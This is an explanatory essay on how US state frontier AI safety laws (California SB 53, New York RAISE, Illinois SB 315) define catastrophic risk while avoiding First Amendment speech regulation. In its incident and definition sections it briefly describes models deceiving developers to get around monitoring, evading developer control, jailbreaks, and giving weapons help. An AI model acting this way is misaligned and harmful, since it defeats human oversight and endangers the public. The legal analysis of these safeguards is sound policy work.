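# Drafting frontier AI safety bills to exclude content and speech regulation

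## Background: frontier AI bills and the free-speech rules they meet

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial-intelligence models. Three US states have enacted one: California with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). All three cover only catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk of mass death, mass injury or more than a billion dollars of property damage, arising in one of a few listed ways. They impose no duties about bias, misinformation or offensive answers.

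This narrow scope serves a constitutional purpose as well as political ones. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars state and federal governments from abridging the freedom of speech. These models produce images, code and other material, but their output is mostly words, so a law intended to make the models safer can end up regulating speech.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

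"Frontier model" is a loose term. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado uses it for the few general-purpose models powerful enough that they might cause mass casualties or enormous damage, and warns that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless ones. The three legislatures define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks. The count of operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, later stages in which a developer adjusts the behavior of a model it has already trained.

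This figure appeals to drafters worried about speech because an inspector can apply it without reading anything the model has written. But computing power is only a proxy for danger. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. They told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, beginning by January 1, 2027.

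The laws then sort companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. New York and Illinois will both require large developers to file a statement with the state from January 2027 and will publish the names of those that do.

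### How three states came to nearly the same text

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, after it passed the legislature in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of its successor, SB 53. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators also narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to change by regulation who counts as a covered developer. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

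New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered a model only if it passed the computing threshold and also cost more than $100 million in computing to train, a different test from California's. The governor signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the original with language close to California's and adopted California's test for coverage, but kept several of New York's own provisions.

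Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law restored the outside audit that California had given up, which no other US jurisdiction requires (Dunne 2026). Dunne thinks the three laws look deliberately coordinated. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national compliance standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus. Drafting choices in the California text, good or bad, have thus tended to spread to other states' bills.

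### What the laws require

The duties in the table below come from three statutory texts. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the whole California act. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote RAISE. The third text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315.

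| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's signature | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
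| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, for large developers |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filing with the state | No | Every two years, with fee | Yearly, with fee |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws center on the safety framework, a document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the company would regard a model as dangerous, the measures it would then apply, its use of outside testers, the risks of using a model inside the company, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves). The company, not the state, sets these thresholds. Once the company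 publishes them, it commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework.

According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) on putting SB 53 into practice, the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards because they hold much of the relevant expertise and the technology changes quickly. It also gives public bodies some means of checking. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey likewise considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that moves faster than prescriptive rules can.

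The obvious drawback is that a company can more easily keep its promises by promising little. New York's drafters may have had this in mind when they required a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. California requires only an account of how the company "approaches" them.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model or substantial change to an old one. The report contains mostly plain facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security-related material. All frontier developers must refrain from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a reasonable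 statement made in good faith does not violate this rule.

Developers give the state other information in confidence. Large developers send summaries of the risks they have found in their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another schedule. Frontier developers of any size report critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or injury caused by interference with model weights or loss of control over a model. They also report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. These reports are exempt from state public-records laws.

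The whistleblower sections in California and Illinois protect employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A company may not stop these employees from telling the authorities or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The RAISE Act has no equivalent sections.

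In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the main civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. The penalty clauses do not mention smaller frontier developers, even though they must provide incident reports and the basic transparency report.

### Conduct and speech

A court might still examine these duties because of how First Amendment law classifies statutes, even though none of them looks much like censorship.

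The First Amendment restrains only the government. A company may decide that its chatbot will not discuss a subject, but a state that orders the company to do so must be ready to justify the order in court. Companies have speech rights, and the Supreme Court has long held that the Amendment also protects readers and listeners, so a drafter gains little by pointing out that a machine has no rights.

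The first question is whether a law regulates speech or only conduct. A fire code applies to a bookshop as it does to a bakery, and the owner isn't exempt because the shop sells books. Complying may cost the bookseller money and so slightly reduce the supply of books, an effect lawyers call an incidental burden on speech. A state can usually defend such a law by showing that it is rationally related to a legitimate purpose, which is easy to do.

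The state may punish price-fixing and fraud even when people commit them through words, and the First Amendment can protect acts that involve no words. Whether it does can depend on the government's reason for punishing the act. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War, because the government needed the cards intact to run the draft, a reason unrelated to his message. In 1989 the Court ruled for a man who had burned an American flag, because Texas objected to what the burning expressed. Courts look for the government's reason first in the words of the statute.

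How courts treat a law that regulates speech depends largely on whether it is content-based, meaning it applies because of the speech's subject or message. A limit on loudspeaker volume after 10 p.m. is content-neutral, while a ban on using loudspeakers to discuss elections is content-based. A ban on using them to criticize the mayor is also viewpoint-based because it takes a side, and courts treat that as the worst kind of content-based law.

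Government can also violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. In the classic case, from 1943, the Supreme Court held that a public school could not force children to salute the flag. The principle also protects businesses, and it applies to statements of fact as well as belief. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a law requiring someone to say something specific usually counts as content-based, because it dictates what the speaker says. They also state that when government compels a company to publish information about its products, as it does through laws like SB 53, it is regulating the company's speech.

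Commercial speech gets less protection. Its core is speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement, but courts also consider whether the speech promotes a product or has an economic motive. The limits of the category are unclear, which can matter a great deal because a duty to speak that falls outside it will usually face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass.

### The three levels of review

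**Strict scrutiny** is the default for content-based laws. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, meaning that the aim is of the highest importance and the law restricts no more speech than the aim requires. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that laws rarely survive this test. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, once set looser size and time limits for outdoor political signs than for signs directing people to events such as church services. Nobody had accused the town of hostility to churches, but the rules were content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which limit applied. The town cited traffic safety and the look of its streets to justify them. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck the rules down because directional signs were no uglier or more distracting than the larger political signs the town allowed.

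The **Central Hudson test** is the middle level of scrutiny and applies to commercial speech. The government must show that its interest is substantial, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary. The test comes from a 1980 case over a New York rule that barred electric utilities from running advertisements that promoted electricity use. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban advanced it. But the Court found that the ban restricted more speech than necessary, because it also suppressed advertisements for efficient appliances and services that would not have raised consumption.

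The **Zauderer test**, the lenient one, covers compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The government must show that the disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and that the duty is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that reach this test pass it. The test is named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisement, but courts have since applied it to other disclosures, such as country-of-origin labels on meat. Such a label states a fact that few people would dispute, and the seller remains free to say other things about the meat.

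The judge's choice of test therefore matters a great deal, and Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that it has become harder to predict. Judges disagree about what counts as commercial speech, how much scientific or political dispute makes a fact "controversial", and whether the Zauderer test reaches beyond misleading advertisements. A drafter in 2026 cannot assume that a duty to publish facts will get the lenient treatment.

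Prior restraint is a separate danger. It is an order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication rather than penalising it afterwards, and courts presume that it is invalid. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the federal government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government argued that national security was at stake.

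None of the three state laws lets an official block a model because of what it might say or do. New York and Illinois come somewhat closer than California, because they bar a large developer from operating a frontier model until it files its statement and pays its share of the costs. But the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, so it resembles a business registration more than an application for permission to publish.

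### The drafter's problem

Drafting an AI safety statute requires more attention to the First Amendment than drafting a car-safety statute, because defining the harm, the forbidden act or the required disclosure may make the AI law depend on what somebody says.

How a bill defines harm can determine whether officials have to judge speech. If the harm is the spread of false claims about vaccines, an official must read the model's answers and decide which are false before anyone can know whether the developer complied. If the harm is more than fifty deaths from a biological weapon, the official investigates an event. The same distinction applies to the act a bill regulates. A duty to secure model weights concerns property and security, whereas a duty to stop a model from explaining something concerns the explanation. It also applies to disclosure. A company that must publish which safety tests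 it ran is reporting facts about its product, while one that must publish its opinion of which answers are hateful has to take a position on a public controversy, in a form the state has chosen.

The choice is harder than the pairs suggest. All three state laws list expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as the first route to catastrophe, and a chatbot's assistance is text. The safety framework is also speech, which the state compels. The drafters of SB 53 and its successors could not keep speech out of their statutes altogether, but they could decide how much speech to cover and where, and whether the government's reason for each intrusion would relate to the message.

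## Choosing which harms the bill will cover

The harms that a frontier AI bill names largely determine whether it regulates speech. A drafter can write one broad bill covering discrimination, false information and weapons, several bills with one purpose each, or a bill that covers only catastrophes and leaves other harms to other statutes. California, New York and Illinois each passed a catastrophe-only bill.

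### The case for each design

A broad bill suits a technology in which the same model may misjudge a job applicant and help a hacker. It can also give the model's developer a single set of definitions and a single regulator. But some parts of a broad bill are more vulnerable in court than others. If a court finds a misinformation duty unconstitutional, it can often strike that duty and keep the rest, but the litigation may delay the whole act. Opponents in the legislature can also defeat the bill by attacking only its least popular clause.

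Single-purpose bills avoid this because each rests on its own evidence, and if one fails, the others are unaffected. But this approach produces many bills. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, staff reported that dozens of AI bills were moving through the legislature at once and urged members to agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant before passing them. Single-purpose bills also leave any harm that none of them names unregulated.

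A bill that covers only catastrophic harms has the advantage that companies and officials both want to prevent them, at least in principle. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for a working group that California's governor convened, observes that incident-reporting systems work well for risks that both regulators and industry want to reduce. It advises starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because governments in other fields have asked for too much and lost the important reports among the trivial ones. This advice is only about incident reporting, but the reasoning applies fairly well to safety frameworks.

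### SB 1047 and the veto

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls it the first state or national bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models. An early version covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage, equally costly crimes that a model commits on its own, and other threats of similar severity. The Senate committee's staff acknowledged that people had also used AI to spread misinformation and worsen inequality, but said the bill targeted "the more catastrophic possibilities".

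Although the bill covered few harms, it would have imposed heavy duties on developers. They would have had to build in a way to shut a model down, submit to outside audits, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff argued that the ban on release would apply only in extreme cases and that Californians should expect at least that much from the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called the bill's requirements infeasible and the subject a federal matter. A Chamber-led coalition of trade associations also argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger.

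Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state should act before a catastrophe, but objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

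Acting on that last complaint would have meant covering more than catastrophes. A law based on critical decisions would soon have extended to hiring and lending, where biased systems cause much of their harm. Wiener did not adopt the suggestion when he tried again.

### The working group's report

Newsom asked academic and policy leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a study of how California should govern AI. Their working group published its final report on June 17, 2025. Bommasani and Singer were the lead writers.

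The group took no position on any bill. It focused on frontier models because that was how it understood Newsom's request, and it did not cover AI's effects on jobs, the environmental effects of data centers or the full range of possible misuse. So the governor's request had narrowed the subject before Wiener used the report.

The group's account of the evidence doesn't obviously favor a law limited to catastrophic harms. Drawing on an international scientific review by 96 experts, Bommasani and colleagues list scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations as harms with clear evidence. They describe the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing. Between the March draft and the final version, they added new evidence about recent models, including a test on which OpenAI's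 o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Still, a drafter who ranked harms by strength of evidence in mid-2025 would have put bias and fake images ahead of these catastrophic risks.

Two of the report's arguments, however, support a narrower scope. One is that policymakers should concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of earlier tools such as search engines. The other is that where evidence is inconclusive, government should adopt policies that produce more of it, such as disclosure and incident reporting. A transparency law therefore suits the harms that officials understand least. A legislature does not need more company reports before it acts against child sexual abuse images, for example. The working group never drew this conclusion about scope, but it seems to me the best argument for a disclosure law confined to catastrophes.

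### The rewriting of SB 53

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. The version before the California Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025 would have set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster and protected whistleblowers who reported "critical risks", according to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener added the requirements for safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports in July, after the working group had finished.

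He explained his reasons most clearly in his statement to the Assembly's privacy committee. He cited the working group's finding of growing evidence for "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", but left off the first item on the group's list, large-scale effects on the labor market.

The committee staff's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), discusses propaganda, election deepfakes and bias at some length as risks of frontier models, then explains that the bill's high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". It justifies the list of capabilities by marginal risk, since each had required expert knowledge before frontier models.

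This better explains why the list includes weapons and cyberattacks than why it omits propaganda. The same staff cited studies in which chatbots were more persuasive than humans, especially when the chatbots had personal information about the people they were persuading. That looks like a new capability too, so the choice of harms must have depended mostly on severity.

By September, Wiener had narrowed the bill again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the changes to "opposition concerns". Besides the cuts to audits and coverage described above, the amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and replaced public reports on the risks of internal use with confidential summaries. They also exempted some risks that arise from already public information. This last change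 bears directly on speech, but the committee's staff gave no constitutional reason for it.

In the parts of their letter that the committee reprinted, the Chamber and two technology trade associations objected to the bill's focus on large developers, the risk to trade secrets, the special whistleblower rules and the fines for what they called paperwork errors, but they did not call the bill censorship.

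### The negotiation in New York

New York's original RAISE Act also covered only catastrophic harms, in categories close to those in SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul and the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, therefore had little reason to argue over which harms to cover and argued instead over what companies would have to do.

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul's first proposal was nearly identical to SB 53, and she initially treated it as her best offer. The legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, firmer wording for safety plans and a new state office with broader authority than anything in California's law. They gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models and a coverage test based on computing costs. The test would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue and more developers in China.

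Gounardes complained of "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was not the ceiling on AI safety. Route Fifty reports no remarks by Gounardes, Bores or Hochul about bias, misinformation or free speech.

### Why content harms stayed out

Wiener and the committee staff gave the best-documented reason, that mass harm is different enough from other harms to need its own regime. There is less evidence for the other explanations.

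Industry opposition weakened these bills, but lobbyists did not remove bias or misinformation from SB 1047 or SB 53, because neither bill had covered them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the dilution of SB 53 to lobbying, and the committee's own account of the September amendments supports this. Phillips-Robins and Singer trace the later bills' emphasis on transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047, whose critics attacked its liability rules, shutdown requirement and fixed computing threshold. A broader bill would probably have drawn more opposition, but this is a guess, since nobody introduced one.

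**Existing law and parallel bills** appear in the record, though not quite as a reason for limiting which harms SB 1047 covered. In his veto message, Newsom noted that the legislature had sent him bills on misinformation, deepfakes and online privacy, and that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. He was defending his record on AI and did not argue that SB 1047 could safely omit those subjects. SB 1047 stated that its duties supplemented those in other laws. It is reasonable to infer that the bill left some harms for other laws to address, but I have found no sponsor who said so.

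In the records consulted, no sponsor, committee analyst or governor cites the First Amendment as a reason for leaving out content harms, though lawyers might suggest that explanation first. The closest statement is a warning by Bommasani and colleagues that disclosure rules may compel speech. They strengthened their discussion of this problem after public comments on the draft. Their advice for avoiding a challenge largely restates the Zauderer test, and it concerns what companies must publish, not which harms a law should cover.

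Wiener built SB 53 on that report, so he and his staff very likely knew of the constitutional problem, but it is unclear whether it influenced their list of harms. The documents' silence is weak evidence either way, since legislators take legal advice in private and don't want to publicize a bill's weak points. The silence may even help the states in court. A company challenging SB 53, for example, would want to quote a sponsor who hoped to suppress some kind of speech, and these documents contain no such quotation.

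**Fear of censorship accusations** has the least evidence behind it. Nobody in these records mentions it, so the case rests on political circumstances. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that a Republican, Representative Sarah Lightner, introduced a similar bill in Michigan, and the July version of SB 53 passed the Assembly's privacy committee 10–0. A bill that told companies to police misinformation would have struggled to attract the same range of support, and a sponsor could have recognized this without saying so.

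### The harms left to other laws

One objection to these statutes is that they prepare for disasters that may never happen and ignore injuries that people already suffer. SB 53 does not help a tenant whom a screening system wrongly rejects or a teenager whose classmates make a fake nude image of her. An employee who discovers that a frontier model is biased against older job applicants cannot use the act's whistleblower section and must rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report violations of other statutes. Newsom warned that neglecting small models could create a false sense of security, and his warning applies just as well to neglecting common harms.

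Defenders of the narrow approach can reply that other statutes can cover these harms, often better. Laws against fraud and employment discrimination apply whether or not the offender used AI. Colorado legislated directly on algorithmic discrimination, and California has taken up chatbots and children in separate bills. Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators may be able to address many AI risks under their existing powers, and that reviewing those powers would show where the gaps are.

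This reply relies on other statutes, but some never pass, and courts may block those that do. A few weeks after Newsom signed a 2024 law against deceptive AI-made election material, a federal judge halted most of it on First Amendment grounds. Putting the same rule in a frontier AI act would not have saved it, because the judge would have applied the same constitutional test. It would only have drawn the act's provisions on weapons and cyberattacks into the dispute.

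The Constitution is the main reason for the gap on misinformation, and a broader frontier bill could have done little to close it. Leaving out bias is harder to defend, because the law already forbids refusing to hire someone because of race or age, and a state can regulate the software behind that decision without judging anyone's opinions. The drafters had more freedom to include discrimination than the free-speech explanation suggests, and leaving it out made its victims dependent on other laws.

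## Writing the definition of catastrophic harm

A legislature that regulates only catastrophic harm still has to define it. Most of the duties in SB 53, from the safety framework to the whistleblower rules, depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk". If the definition covered propaganda or insulting answers, companies would have to test for, document and report them.

### The elements of the California definition

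In AGORA's copy of the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does something on a short list.

A risk has to meet every part of this test. Under the statute, expert help with a weapon counts only when a developer could also foresee the death toll or the damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary is a little misleading because it lists the casualty threshold and the listed conduct as parallel items, which suggests that such help is enough by itself.

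Because the definition concerns a risk, it applies before anyone is hurt. The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and "material" is harder to interpret because it could refer to how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or both. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping somebody kill a million people. That is very unlikely, but the expected toll is 100 deaths. A cautious company would treat this risk as material, but the act doesn't make clear whether it is.

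The definition also requires that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model materially contribute to the harm. Storage matters because a thief could steal the weights of a model that the developer never released. "Materially contribute" is a fairly loose standard, since it can be met even if the developer is not the main cause and another person chose to do the harm.

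New York's legislators tried stricter wording. An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act held a developer responsible for another person's act if the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was stricter still. It required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and that the developer have had a reasonable way to prevent or reduce the harm.

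A strict causal test helps keep speech outside a statute's scope, because persuasion causes harm only when a listener decides to act on it. How strict the test needs to be depends on what the bill penalizes. The original RAISE Act would have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so companies had good reason to want a narrow definition of causation. SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their own frameworks, not for the catastrophe itself, so a looser causal test is less of a problem there.

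The **single-incident rule** probably excludes more speech than any other element except the list, because harm from words tends to build up over many conversations, each with a different person. The July 2025 draft was broader and covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for that month's hearing. By September the drafters had cut "scheme" and "course of conduct", which removed most arguments for adding up small harms.

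The threshold is more than 50 casualties, and on the most natural reading deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total. The act does not define "serious injury". Its list of reportable incidents uses "bodily injury", so a lawyer could argue that the legislature left "bodily" out of this definition on purpose and that severe psychological harm counts. That reading would bring the definition closer to covering the effects of speech than its drafters probably wanted. Changing the phrase to "serious bodily injury" would rule it out.

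Property can be tangible or intangible. Destroyed data and stolen cryptocurrency can therefore count toward the billion dollars along with burned buildings.

California's whistleblower chapter repeats the whole definition but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's framework does not have to cover that model.

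### The list of ways the harm may arise

The list has three entries and no words such as "including" or "other" that would let a court add a fourth.

The first entry, **weapons assistance**, applies only when the model provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is the only entry that a model's answer to a person can satisfy by itself, so it most directly raises the question of whether dangerous information is protected speech. "Expert-level" excludes the kind of help a school textbook gives.

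The second entry covers **unsupervised conduct**. The model must act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct must be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The July draft also covered a model that could "assist in" a cyberattack. Removing those words excluded a good deal of text and code from the definition, because a model usually assists a hacker by writing one or the other.

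The change had a serious drawback. If a criminal asks a frontier model for malicious software but personally chooses the targets and launches the attack, the attack now falls outside this entry, even if the damage reaches $5 billion. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the list in their September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), partly by noting that a frontier model can write the code for a virus. But under the text they were analyzing, writing that code for a human attacker was no longer enough to meet this entry.

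The third entry, **evading the control** of the developer or user, is the broadest because it does not limit how the model then causes harm. A model that escaped its developer and persuaded a crowd to commit violence could qualify. But an investigator would first ask whether the model had escaped, which doesn't depend on what the model said, so this is less of a speech problem than it seems.

The entry should not be read to cover "jailbreaks", in which users write clever prompts to get answers the developer has forbidden. Jailbreaks are common, and if every one counted as evading the developer's control, each company's content policy would become part of the definition. The wording suggests that they don't count, because the model has to do the evading, and in a jailbreak the user does it. But a drafter could easily make the exclusion explicit.

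### What the exclusions keep out

Three exclusions follow the list in SB 53, and a fourth stands in a section of its own.

The first exclusion covers risks from information that the model outputs if people can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia entry on nerve agents does not create a catastrophic risk under the definition, even if a reader misuses the information. The exclusion probably does not protect a model that combines scattered facts from twenty papers into a working protocol, because no public source presents them in a similar form. Committee staff drew a similar distinction between a search engine, which can point a person to material on deadly pathogens, and a model that guides the person through making one.

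SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had a different version. The text that passed in August 2024 required the information to be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person" from any public source other than a model covered by the bill. A developer might therefore have pointed to a smaller chatbot that gave the same answer. SB 53 rules this out by not counting any foundation model as a public source. But it has no ordinary-person test, so a developer could perhaps rely on an obscure but public technical report.

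The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military cyber operation that uses a frontier model. California has little power to supervise such operations, and the exclusion means a company does not have to describe them in a state filing. The exclusion does not mention state agencies or foreign governments, and it does not cover unlawful federal activity.

The **other-software exclusion** removes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. For example, a criminal group might build its own ransomware and use a frontier model only to translate the ransom note. The attack may cost billions, but the model added almost nothing. The causation test in the main definition would probably exclude this harm anyway, so the exclusion mostly reassures developers whose models are built into other companies' products.

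Under the **equity clause**, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. Without it, false statements could easily pass the dollar threshold. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by roughly $136 billion within minutes, then recovered. The clause excludes such losses and also stops anyone from counting a victim company's falling share price as part of the cost of a cyberattack. Because it mentions only equity, losses on bonds or digital tokens could still count if the model caused them in one of the listed ways.

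### The six texts compared

The table compares SB 53 with the other bills. It uses the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois act as the General Assembly passed it. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used "critical harm" where the others use "catastrophic risk".

| Text | People | Money | Single incident? | Ways the harm may arise | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
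| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million in damage | No | Weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; crime with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity | Public information; other software; harm not due to the developer's handling of the model |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Incident, scheme or course of conduct | Weapon; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; serious crime with limited human intervention; evading control | None |
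| SB 53, final | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Yes | Weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or one of four crimes; evading control | Public information; federal activity; other software; equity |
| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | No | Weapon; unsupervised crime | None, but a strict test for harm by another person |
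| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 | As final SB 53 | Yes | As final SB 53 | As final SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | As final SB 53 | Yes | As final SB 53 | As final SB 53 |

Only SB 1047 mentions critical infrastructure, which it defines as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. Both versions of SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois act mention cyberattacks on any target but not critical infrastructure. The original RAISE Act mentions neither, so a cyberattack would have counted only if it was a crime the model committed without meaningful human intervention.

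Dropping "infrastructure" made sense. A legislature that uses the term has to decide whether a payroll company or a cloud provider qualifies, and the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion already excludes trivial attacks. But SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack", and some people use the word loosely enough to include floods of fake accounts. A drafter who wants to exclude influence campaigns should define the word as breaking into, damaging or disabling computer systems.

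SB 1047 also covered a model that provided "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a kind of assistance that the final SB 53 does not cover. SB 1047's weapons entry counted only mass casualties, so a chemical attack that ruined a port but hurt nobody would have had to qualify under another part of the definition.

The laws now in force or about to take effect differ little in how they define catastrophic harm. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois definition as "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. New York put the equity clause in its own section, while Illinois put it in the penalty section of its bill. New York also kept one sentence of the strict causal test in its original act. That sentence lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm.

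### Six invented cases

The following hypothetical cases each involve a frontier model. The question in each is whether the event would be a catastrophic risk that has come true, which the developer would have to report as a critical safety incident. The answer also shows whether the developer should have considered that kind of event in its framework.

A man with little training gets a detailed protocol from a chatbot, grows a bacterium and releases it at a conference, sickening 60 people. There was one release, and biological weapons are on the definition's list. Whether the definition covers the case depends first on whether the help was expert-level and whether a similar protocol was already public. If he could have copied the same steps from a website, the exclusion removes the case. If the model corrected his mistakes and filled gaps in the published methods, the definition still covers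 it.

Sixty illnesses may not be enough either, since each must amount to a serious injury. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant salad bars with salmonella. Of those, 45 went to the hospital and none died. If only the hospital patients had serious injuries, the attack would have fallen short of the threshold.

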